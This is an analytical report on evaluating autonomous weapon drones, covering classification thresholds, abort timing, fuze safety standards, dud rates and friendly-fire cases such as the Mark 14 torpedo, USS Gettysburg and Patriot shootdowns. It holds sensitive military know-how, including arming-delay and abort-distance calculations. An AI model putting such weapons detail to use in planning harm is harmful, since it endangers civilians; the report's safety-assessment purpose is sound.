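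A better rule requires the view to change between one label and the next. As the drone closes from 500 metres to 250, which takes about eight seconds, the vehicle doubles in width in the image and the loader arm may become recognisable. Viewing the vehicle from another side or through a different kind of sensor also helps, though a good decoy may pass all these checks.

Requiring several images to agree also increases misses. If the classifier recognises a real tank in 90 per cent of images, and its misses are independent, it will recognise the tank in three images in a row only 73 per cent of the time. Requiring recognition in at least four out of five images instead raises this to 92 per cent.

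### Breaking off an attack

The weapon should be able to cancel its attack after committing to it. Reasons to cancel include a changed label, an old image, an uncertain position, a person walking up to the target, the target leaving the permitted area, and the time limit running out. An assessor should trigger each of these on an unarmed flight, because a condition in the software's settings may only produce a warning without cancelling the attack.

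There is also a point after which cancelling no longer works. Take a drone that flies at 30 metres a second, needs 0.2 seconds to react and can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. To pass 10 metres to one side of the target, it needs

√(2 × 10 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.4 seconds

Adding the reaction time gives 1.6 seconds, or about 48 metres of flight, so anything the software detects in the last 50 metres comes too late for the weapon to turn away. At 50 metres, a seven-metre tank spans about 155 pixels in the example camera, which gives the software a very good view before that point. If the developer makes the decision final at 300 metres, where the tank spans about 26 pixels, the software loses most of that detail.

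A drone that has broken off an attack may still have an armed warhead, which endangers the crew if the drone flies home, or whoever finds it if it comes down in a field. The assessor needs to know whether breaking off also makes the fuze safe, and how the crew can tell before approaching.

### What the weapon does when unsure or out of contact

A weapon needs separate defaults for uncertainty about an object and for loss of the radio link, because losing the link provides no information about whether the vehicle in view is a tank. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), an analyst on the US Joint Staff, counts the ability to keep operating when communications fail among the main advantages of autonomy. An army is unlikely to buy a weapon that returns to base whenever the enemy jams it. But Hall also concludes from the record of automatic defensive weapons that they need safeguards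 against civilian casualties, premature use of force and attacks on their own side.

These two aims are compatible if every existing limit still applies after the drone loses contact. The drone can keep searching the same area for the same kinds of target until its time runs out, and it does not attack an object if its identification is uncertain. The Russian program that reportedly makes a jammed drone strike anywhere instead removes the requirement for a target when the link is lost.

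Even with the limits in force, nobody can call the drone back once the link fails. If a friendly patrol then enters the area or a ceasefire begins, the drone will carry on with its old instructions. Those instructions will be at most thirty minutes out of date if the limit is thirty minutes, but a great deal may have changed if the limit is a day.

Holding fire by default is unsafe for a weapon that defends against missiles, so the designers of a ship's defensive gun may reasonably accept more false alarms over open sea than a drone's designers could over a road.

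### The legal rule on doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The United States has not joined the protocol. According to *2023 DoD Manual Revision – Redefining Doubt*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, the US military's Law of War Manual denied in 2016 that customary law, which binds all states, included a presumption of civilian status. The 2023 revision adopted one.

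The rule doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. According to a passage from the older manual quoted in the institute's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, a presumption would require more certainty than attackers can realistically have in war. Supporters replied that the standard need not be so strict. *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023), from the same series, cites an earlier proposal to presume civilian status in any of three situations: the officer has little or no reason to think the person belongs to enemy forces, most of the evidence indicates a civilian, or the officer is not "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. Any one of these is sufficient, so most cases depend on the last, which is the strictest. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a former combat soldier and military lawyer complains that the 2023 manual gives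 no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. Lawfare also describes that standard as essential to understanding the change's effects.

Software can't apply "fairly confident" without a number, so someone must choose a minimum score even though the law doesn't set one. Publishing that number would at least let other people examine the choice. It would also show how weak some verbal standards are. If "more likely than not" were enough, a force could attack 100 people who each had a 51 per cent chance of being a fighter, even though it should expect 49 of them to be civilians.

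But no single figure can replace the legal test. A confidence score may not match how often the label is right, and the label may not describe legal status. If software gives a 95 per cent probability that a man is carrying a rifle, and 60 per cent of the people who carry rifles in that district are fighters, the chance that he is a fighter with a rifle is only about 57 per cent. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target, so a commander who could resolve the remaining doubt by waiting a minute can't ignore it just because the score was above 90. A threshold is more defensible as the minimum score for any attack than as permission to attack everything above it.

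Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law requires attackers to make reasonable judgments in good faith, based on the information they have or should have, and has never required certainty. He imagines a drone that recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it met 10 armoured vehicles and 20 buses, it would attack about 10 of the vehicles and 2 of the buses. Trumbull calls this legally problematic at first sight, but thinks commanders could reduce the risk by flying the drone only at night, when children are not on the buses, and keeping it at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) from schools.

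Those limits would help protect school buses because people know where the buses are parked overnight. They would do little to protect an ambulance that the software also misclassifies as armour, if nobody included ambulances in the tests. The 150-metre margin also depends on the drone's estimate of its own position, which can be tens of metres off if the drone navigates by stored pictures.

An attack on a correctly labeled target is still illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Trumbull describes a drone that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours and might find its target tank in an empty field or on a city street. An attack rule that checks only the label, score and position would treat both cases the same way.

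### What a fuze is for

A fuze has to keep a munition from exploding during handling and transport, then arm it and detonate it at a given time or position, according to *Explosive Weapon Effects* (2017), a report from GICHD, a Geneva centre that specialises in explosive hazards. Arming allows the trigger to detonate the warhead, which it should not be able to do beforehand. Safe separation is the distance at which a detonation would no longer endanger the launch crew.

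Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing, gives the highest failure rates that the American safety standard accepts for launched munitions:

| Period | Unintended arming | Unintended detonation |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

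Most fuzes of the First World War era relied on one safety mechanism. Fuzes of the Second World War began to require two independent physical conditions before arming. If each safeguard fails once in a thousand times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. The risk is higher if a single cause, such as extreme cold or an assembly mistake, can disable both. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an older edition of the standard reproduced online by Integrated Publishing, therefore requires the two safeguards to respond to different conditions, at least one of which occurs only after launch begins.

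Redington explains that safety analysts may assume the software fails every time. If the physical safeguards alone keep the risk low enough, analysts don't have to work out every way the software could fail. An attack rule has no such backup, because once the drone is far from its crew and has armed, the software may be the only thing preventing an attack on a bus.

The standard's limits on failure apply only until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. A fuze can meet these limits and still detonate over the wrong village or fail on impact. Redington mentions a separate board that considers reliability and unexploded munitions, so an assessor should ask for its findings as well as the fuze safety certificate.

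A time delay does not guarantee a safe distance. A drone that arms ten seconds after take-off is 300 metres away if it flies at 30 metres a second, but 50 metres away if it climbs at 5 metres a second. If it catches on a branch at take-off, it arms beside the crew. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires the delay to ensure a safe distance under all the conditions defined for the weapon's use. For a small drone, the assessor should check that these include a slow take-off, a strong headwind and an early return.

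Once the warhead is armed, an impact fuze detonates it when it hits something, sometimes after a delay of milliseconds so that the explosion happens inside a building or vehicle. A timed fuze detonates it after a set period, from seconds to days. A proximity fuze detonates it at a set distance from an object, often above the ground. GICHD reports that exploding a shell in the air can as much as double the area it affects. This may suit an attack on troops in a field but can greatly increase civilian harm in a town.

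### Early, late, misplaced and absent detonation

A detonation is early if it happens before the condition that should trigger it, and late if it happens after the intended moment. It is misplaced if the fuze responds correctly to something that isn't the target. It is absent if the warhead should have gone off but didn't.

| Error | Example | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The warhead explodes during launch or on the way | The crew, or people beneath the flight path |
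| Late | The drone passes through a thin wall before exploding | People behind or beyond the target |
| Misplaced | The drone hits a tree or overhead cable | People near that object |
| Absent | The drone strikes a roof and lies there intact | Residents, rescuers and clearance teams |

Reducing one kind of error can increase another. A more sensitive impact fuze should leave fewer duds on soft ground, but it may also go off when it brushes a twig. A developer who reports fewer duds should therefore also report early and misplaced detonations from the same trials.

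A dud can endanger people immediately. UN News (2026) reports a UN official's account of a drone that struck a Ukrainian apartment building at night without exploding. Responders evacuated the residents because they could not safely stay there.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that had several serious faults, each of which hid another. Its designers meant it to pass under a ship and explode when it sensed the ship's magnetism. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, an official history (Cox, 2017), reports that submarines in the Pacific had fired more than 800 torpedoes with very little result before tests identified the first fault. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, at first blamed the submarine captains.

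After taking command of a submarine force in June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had submarines fire torpedoes into nets. The tests showed that the torpedoes ran about 10 feet (3 metres) deeper than set. Many captains then set the depth to zero, but torpedoes running at the right depth exploded early or failed to explode far more often. On 9 April 1943, the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range. Seven would have hit, but they exploded too soon and only lightly damaged one ship.

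Some torpedoes exploded close to the submarine just after arming, and others exploded early but near enough to the target to look like hits, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. An early detonation can therefore be recorded as a success if the only evidence is an explosion near the target.

On 24 June 1943, the Navy ordered crews to switch off the magnetic trigger. That stopped the premature detonations but exposed a fault in the contact trigger, which was more likely to fail when a torpedo struck at a right angle. Lockwood's staff confirmed this with drop tests and by firing torpedoes at cliffs. Until a repair was ready, captains aimed for glancing hits, which reduced the number of duds. The Mark 14 became reliable only in early 1944. The Navy never completely cured its tendency to run in circles, and in October 1944 a torpedo of a newer type circled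 back and sank the submarine that had fired it, the *Tang*.

Before the war, the Navy had not tested production torpedoes against a real target, partly because each cost about $160,000 in today's money. Its exercise torpedoes carried a camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and testers counted a run as a success if the torpedo passed under a ship. They tested the torpedo's path and assumed the fuze would work. A drone developer makes the same assumption if they count every tank touched by an unarmed drone as destroyed.

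The Navy's field reports were also misleading. Some captains disabled the magnetic trigger against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Crews who work around a fault may hide it from the people who could repair it, especially if admitting the workaround would get them into trouble.

A precaution can also make a weapon less reliable. American pilots had to drop the Mark 13 aircraft torpedo from low altitude at low speed to protect its parts. Tests after the Battle of Midway showed that this made the torpedo hit the water at a flat angle, which damaged it more. Flying low and slowly had also made the aircraft easier to shoot down.

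### Dud rates in tests and in combat

The best public figures on duds concern submunitions, the small explosives that a shell, rocket or bomb scatters over an area. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), some manufacturers claim that 2 to 5 per cent fail to explode, whereas clearance specialists often report 10 to 30 per cent. The report lists soft ground, vegetation, temperature, age and delivery method among the causes.

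Neither testers nor clearance teams have an ideal sample. Testers know how many submunitions they fired, but they may fire new ones onto firm, open ground. Clearance teams see real battlefields, but they go where people have found duds and may not know how many submunitions landed there. The true average dud rate probably lies between the two ranges, though the rate in a particular marsh or forest could be higher than either.

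Test results can vary widely even for one product. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) found that dud rates in the US Army's acceptance tests were between 2 and 3.3 per cent for artillery submunitions, but between 2 and 23 per cent for those carried by rockets. A launcher's full load of 12 rockets held 7,728 submunitions, so it could leave from about 150 to nearly 1,800 duds. The 23 per cent rate came from rockets that the Army had cooled to −32°C before firing, and it had not repeated the test at temperatures like those of the Gulf War.

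Nobody can check how well these tests predicted combat results, because the Army kept no record of dud rates during the war. US submunitions killed at least 25 American military personnel, and the Army blamed 16 of those deaths on improper handling. Before the war, the Army had given little thought to its own soldiers crossing ground covered with duds. It had expected to use the rockets defensively against a Soviet attack in Europe.

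Figures for American self-destructing landmines differ even more. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) reports that the Pentagon claimed a self-destruct reliability of 99.99 per cent, and that tests of almost 67,000 mines had left no live ones. But a 1998 Army field manual, quoted in the same report, states that 2 to 5 per cent fail to self-destruct as intended.

After the war, a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977 dud American mines. US forces had reported using about 118,000 in the whole war, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have left about 12 duds. The Pentagon could not confirm the contractor's count. The contractor listed 931 mines of the types fired by artillery, but according to the services' own totals, US forces used at most 864 such mines in the war. Either the services' records were incomplete, which they admitted was possible, or the contractor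 misidentified or miscounted some mines.

The remaining 1,046 duds came from aircraft, which had dropped 116,770 mines. If that part of the count is right, at least 0.9 per cent of these mines failed, around 90 times the claimed rate, even with no duds in the other sectors. The test results may have been accurate for the proving ground but a poor guide to performance in Kuwait.

In 2008 the Pentagon set a limit of 1 per cent on unexploded submunitions from cluster weapons used after 2018. It dropped the deadline in 2017 and allowed commanders to use less reliable weapons in extreme situations, the Congressional Research Service reports. When the United States was considering sending cluster shells to Ukraine, the Pentagon promised to send types with dud rates below 2.35 per cent, according to Defense Daily. An assessor who receives a dud rate should ask what ground the submunitions landed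 on and how old they were.

### What is missing for recent drones

There is no published rate of early detonations or duds for the fuzes of the main Russian or Ukrainian drones now used in Ukraine, and no published comparison of how those fuzes perform in tests and in combat. Submunition figures are a poor substitute because a drone carries a different warhead and hits its target at a different speed and angle.

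Public complaints about warheads don't show how often fuzes fail. In 2026 Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said his troops had needed six FP-2 drones to destroy a Russian command post when two should have been enough. He blamed poor warheads and called them a constant problem, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. A weak explosion, a late one and a dud could all lead to the same complaint. The drone's maker, Fire Point, buys its warheads from other companies and says that every twentieth one is cut open for inspection. That can reveal a badly filled casing, but not how often the fuze works when a drone hits a roof at speed.

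Because armies use so many drones, even a low dud rate would leave many live warheads. Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. If half of them struck something with an armed warhead, a dud rate of 2 per cent would leave 2,000 live warheads a month, and 10 per cent would leave 10,000. The share of drones that struck something and the dud rates are assumptions.

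Counting unexploded drones on the ground would not give the dud rate, because some will have crashed after jamming or a flat battery before their fuzes armed, so their warheads were never supposed to explode. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many drones armed and met the condition that should have set them off, and how many of those failed to explode. A crew that gets no video from its drone can't supply either number.

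## Tracing an error through the whole chain

Developers often test the stages of a weapon separately, and it is tempting to multiply the scores. If sensing, classification, tracking, the attack decision and the fuze each work on 95 per cent of flights, the product is

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

which suggests that the weapon succeeds on about 77 flights out of 100. That is right only if the failures are independent. If the same five flights in every hundred defeat every stage, the weapon succeeds on 95. If each stage fails on different flights, it succeeds on 75. The five scores can't show where in this range the true figure lies.

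### Why failures come together

The assumption of independence is more dangerous for safeguards, which matter only when something else has already gone wrong. Suppose a weapon has two safeguards against attacking the wrong vehicle. Each fails in half of all foggy cases and never in clear weather, and there is fog half the time. Each safeguard therefore fails in 25 per cent of all cases. Someone who multiplies the two rates gets

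0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

so both should fail together in 6.25 per cent of cases. But all the failures happen in fog, where each safeguard fails half the time. The correct calculation is

0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.125

or 12.5 per cent, twice the first estimate. Even this assumes that the two fail independently once there is fog. If the thickest patches defeat both at once, they could fail together in as many as 25 per cent of cases, and the second safeguard would add nothing.

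When failures share a common cause, multiplying the separate probabilities therefore makes the weapon look less reliable than it is if every stage has to work, but safer than it is if several safeguards all have to fail before it attacks a bus.

The error rates of successive stages can be multiplied together if each rate is measured on the cases that the earlier stages passed on. Suppose a drone flies past 1,000 civilian vehicles. In separate tests on ordinary traffic, its classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent of civilian vehicles as tanks, a second look from closer range wrongly confirmed 5 per cent, and a final check failed to cancel 10 per cent of wrong attacks. Multiplying these rates predicts one wrong attack for every 4,000 vehicles. In flight, however, the second look examines only the 50 vehicles that the classifier has already flagged, which are the ones that look most like tanks.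 If it confirms 30 of them and the final check lets half of those through, the drone attacks 15 of the 1,000 vehicles, which is 60 times the predicted rate.

To get such figures, an evaluator has to follow the same objects through every stage in one trial. Testing a tracker on hand-drawn boxes isn't enough, because in flight the tracker's input includes the classifier's mistakes.

An assessor can also look for common causes on paper by listing what each stage depends on and checking for repeats. The classifier, the tracker and the software that compares the ground with stored pictures usually share one camera, so a wet lens can degrade all three. Developers may have trained the classifier and the software that checks its labels on the same pictures. Cold weather can weaken the computer's battery and affect the fuze.

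### High detection scores and bad decisions

A few badly timed errors can do more damage than many harmless ones. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with simulated self-driving cars in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. Their system had a detector, a tracker and a planner, which decides how the car should move. They first tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of the detector's typical errors in each of five traffic situations, such as overtaking or turning across oncoming traffic.

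Then they searched for errors that would make it crash. They hid each of the other cars from the planner in turn to find out which ones mattered, and shortened the gap in detection until it was just long enough to cause a collision. Next, a program made small random changes to the errors and kept those that raised the detection score but still led to a crash. In one left turn, the car still crashed when the final version contained a single missed detection and 383 correct ones, whose positions were off by an average of 12 centimetres.

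Most of the errors the search produced scored better than 99 per cent of the detector's ordinary results. They clustered around the moments when the cars came close to each other. Some shifted a car's apparent position a little further each time, which misled the tracker.

The researchers constructed these errors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would occur on a real road. Small random changes usually prevented the collision, which suggests that each dangerous combination is rare. In the simplest situation, following a car along a lane, the search found only errors with lower scores. But the errors looked typical of the detector according to a statistical model of its mistakes, and Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total chance of one occurring.

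The timing of errors matters in the same way for a weapon. If a drone mislabels three images out of 300, its error rate is 1 per cent whether the mistakes are scattered over the flight or occur together just before the attack becomes irreversible. An evaluator should therefore count wrong decisions as well as wrong labels. A developer can also run a search like this one on the weapon's software in simulation to find which small errors lead to an attack on the wrong object.

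### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no operator was in control.

According to Meduza's summary of the New York Times investigation, the Molniya drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The computers held unencrypted data, including pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target.

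Of these pieces of evidence, the recognition code is the best evidence that the software could choose a target. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a missing antenna proves little, because a simple autopilot can fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link. Investigators also have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, since a drone steered through one needs no antenna either. A simple autopilot would not need a Jetson, but a drone might carry one only to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

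Nvidia identified the module from photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. However, Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed them does not appear in the New York Times article. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and based their account of the fatal one on what Ukrainian officials and experts told them and on its similarity to those two.

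| Stage | What investigators reported | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The drones carried cameras | What this drone's camera recorded |
| Classification | Code showed which kinds of object the software could recognise | That this drone was looking for propane tanks, and whether it recognised any |
| Tracking and steering | The drone failed to get round an apartment building and hit a wall | Whether it failed to detect the building, turned too late or lost control |
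| Attack decision | Operators had sent it towards the petrol station | Whether it had already chosen an exact target there |
| Detonation | It exploded near people who were sheltering by the wall | Whether the fuze worked as its designers intended |

The classifier may have worked perfectly. If the drone had recognised a propane tank and was flying towards it, a test of its recognition software would have counted that as correct. The drone killed people because it could not fly round a building, and separate teams testing recognition, tracking and fuzing can easily overlook obstacle avoidance.

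An explosion in the wrong place can also kill more people than one at the intended target. DroneXL reports that, according to the city's acting mayor, Russian drones hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July and killed four people. If that count includes the three who died on 6 July, the drone that missed killed more people than all the other strikes combined. Nobody has published how many of those strikes were autonomous.

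According to Ukrainian officials, some drones in the attack did not explode, and several came down almost whole. These may have been duds, or their warheads may never have armed. Intact drones are the easiest to examine, so investigators may know most about the software in the drones that did not complete their attack. If Russia was testing several versions of the software at once, the drones that exploded may have carried a different version.

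### The USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea. People, not software, chose the targets. The ship was responsible for the air defence of a group led by the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, and Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the group with drones and cruise missiles that night. The *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook jets returning to the carrier for incoming missiles. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed an F/A-18 just after its two crew members ejected, and another narrowly missed a second jet.

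The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later that describes problems at almost every stage. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

The ship also had two systems for recognising friendly aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Link 16 is a data network that shares the positions of friendly forces. Both had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours on the evening before the shootdown. The crew labelled the returning jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

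The equipment faults would have mattered less if everyone had known about them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new team took over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning, and did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. The team had "multiple data points" indicating that the aircraft were friendly. Some of the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

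The missile's hit on the first jet suggests that the ship was tracking the jet's position well enough but had misidentified it, though the published accounts give no measurement of the tracking error. What happened to the second missile is less certain. AP reported that the ship stopped it, and The Washington Times reported that it deactivated before impact. According to The War Zone, the jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. If AP is right, somebody on the ship corrected a mistake in time, but The War Zone's account leaves open the possibility that the crew may simply have been lucky.

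Earlier decisions had left the crew poorly prepared. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The crew had also taken no part in planning that night's strikes, so many of them didn't know when the jets would return.

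Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it.

The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge the decision, but does not mention the identification equipment. Someone who read only the summary might conclude that better training would have been enough to prevent the error. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists faults in the ship's IFF and the aircraft's radar. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across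 the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting the ships' combat software.

### The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 had a trained crew, a working radar and several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why these didn't prevent the error.

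As the Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot's software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The display showed this missile coming straight at the battery. The crew checked for an IFF reply, received none and fired in self-defence, as their rules permitted.

| Check | Why it did not prevent the attack |
|---|---|
| The software's rules for recognising missiles | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them |
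| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado did not reply |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Information from other units | The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The crew's own judgment | They had about a minute, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |

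The checks in the table were not independent. The software treated the missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew then looked for the same reply before firing. A single silent device on the Tornado therefore defeated both checks. Because their communications equipment was missing, the crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace and may have found it harder to get the unencrypted codes.

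The Ministry of Defence established that the battery's encrypted IFF was working and that the other codes were missing. It only inferred that the Tornado's IFF had lost power, because some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. It also judged that the software would probably have relabelled the Tornado if the crew had waited, since the aircraft was about to change course, but nobody can confirm this.

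The IFF had passed a check on the ground before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the flight. Afterwards, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking the IFF after take-off, with someone on the ground confirming the reply. An assessor can apply the same principle to a drone, because a safety device that reports no fault may have failed in a way that also stops it from reporting one.

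The Patriot may have had no fault. Its software correctly applied very broad rules to an aircraft that happened to match them. The Cove, an Australian Army site, draws the lesson that automatic systems work within the limits people give them. If the designers had based the rules on the missiles Iraq was known to have, as the British inquiry recommended, the Tornado might not have matched them.

Accounts of the crew differ. The British inquiry said they were fully trained, though not in recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal describes "newly trained operators" who were monitoring up to 50 tracks. These accounts can both be true if the crew had completed their course but had little experience.

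Much less is public about the American F/A-18 that Patriots shot down on 2 April. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, according to The Register (2004). *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, reports that the system labelled the jet a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005) said there was often too little data to establish exactly why such incidents happened, so nobody outside the classified inquiries can trace this error through every stage.

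Hawley counts 11 attacks by American Patriot units during the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to trust an attack recommendation needs this percentage, not the far lower rate of attacks on friendly aircraft per flight.

### What a human supervisor catches and misses

People could have prevented both attacks, but they made different mistakes. In Iraq, the software produced the wrong label and the crew accepted it. On the *Gettysburg*, the display showed unknown aircraft and the crew decided they were missiles. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* says investigators criticised the *Gettysburg*'s crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. People can over-trust a machine by accepting a wrong answer, or by assuming that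 it would have reported a friendly aircraft if there had been one.

A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence that an object is hostile when friendly aircraft often fail to reply. Suppose a radar detects 1,000 objects, of which 990 are friendly aircraft and 10 are hostile missiles. If one friendly aircraft in a thousand fails to reply, there will be about one silent aircraft and ten silent missiles, so a silent object is hostile about 91 per cent of the time. If one in twenty fails to reply, there will be about 50 silent aircraft, and the figure falls to 17 per cent. If the ship's own receiver is faulty and no replies get through, it falls to 1 per cent, but operators who don't know about the fault will still put it at 91 per cent.

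Over-trust may begin long before operators sit down at a screen. An Army general asked Hawley's team to examine what he called an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. Hawley traces this trust partly to training that consisted of routine drills. The Army also placed inexperienced people in important positions. As designers automated more of the Patriot over 25 years, operators changed from controlling the system to supervising it, but the Army did not adapt their training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in following other air traffic had weakened.

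To correct a machine's error, a supervisor needs information that the machine did not use, time to consider it, and the authority and willingness to object. The Patriot crew lacked most of the information and had about a minute. In the *Gettysburg* case, investigators found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but did not speak up forcefully enough.

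Air Force Times reports that after the first launch, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the crew had identified a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the watch on the group's staff gave an order to hold fire. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch. Investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped it. The *Gettysburg* also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. Someone may have intervened, but the public accounts do not explain the decision.

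These cases can't establish how useful supervisors are overall, because inquiries follow shootdowns and don't count the times an operator rejected a false alarm. People also misidentify targets when software isn't making the recommendation. The Defense Science Board lists a third incident from 2003, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

Supervision can also lead to deaths if it slows a defence that has only seconds to respond. Patriot units fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but thought such a system poorly suited to a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended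 giving operators more control, supported by new displays, software and training. An approval button alone would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew did approve the attack.

Developers can test supervisors much as they test software. In an exercise, they can insert false alarms without warning and count how many the supervisors reject. Some should come with a high confidence score, and some should coincide with a broken IFF or a change of shift. The exercise also needs some real threats, or supervisors could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Comparing their decisions with the software's would show how many errors they corrected and how many they added. Supervisors can't correct the errors of a drone without a link, like those at Zaporizhzhia, after launch, so all human judgment has to go into the decision to send it.

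### Whether such accidents are inevitable

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre argued that accidents with such weapons are unavoidable in the long run. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in unforeseen ways, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. In a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident. Scharre was especially worried about autonomous weapons because many copies could share one flaw, with nobody able to stop them.

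*Machine Failing* (Texas National Security Review, 2024) attributes more of the problem to how armed forces buy and develop software. It argues that many dangerous flaws arise years before an accident, when developers hear too little from the people who will operate the system. If so, better development could prevent accidents that seem inevitable to those operators.

Some features of the night on the Red Sea support Scharre. A helicopter landing, a change of shift, two unreliable identification systems, a faulty radar on another aircraft and an earlier attack than expected all occurred within hours. Each was manageable, and it is hard to imagine a test plan that would have included that exact combination. In a statement to Parliament, the British defence minister, Caplin (2004), said of the Tornado that "no single cause was to blame".

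But people had known about several of the individual faults. The Defense Science Board wrote that the military's encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the determination to fix it. Hawley reports that a series of Patriot tests had revealed problems in classifying aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully correct these problems, and operators' training did not include the information. On the *Gettysburg*, the IFF had been failing for weeks. An organisation can repair a recurring fault without predicting every way it might combine with others.

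Hindsight makes the argument that procurement explains accidents look stronger than it is. After an accident, investigators search for warnings and usually find some, but an army has long lists of known defects, and most of them never kill anyone. To show that the argument is right, one would also have to examine systems that avoided accidents and find that their developers had handled test results better than the developers of systems that had them.

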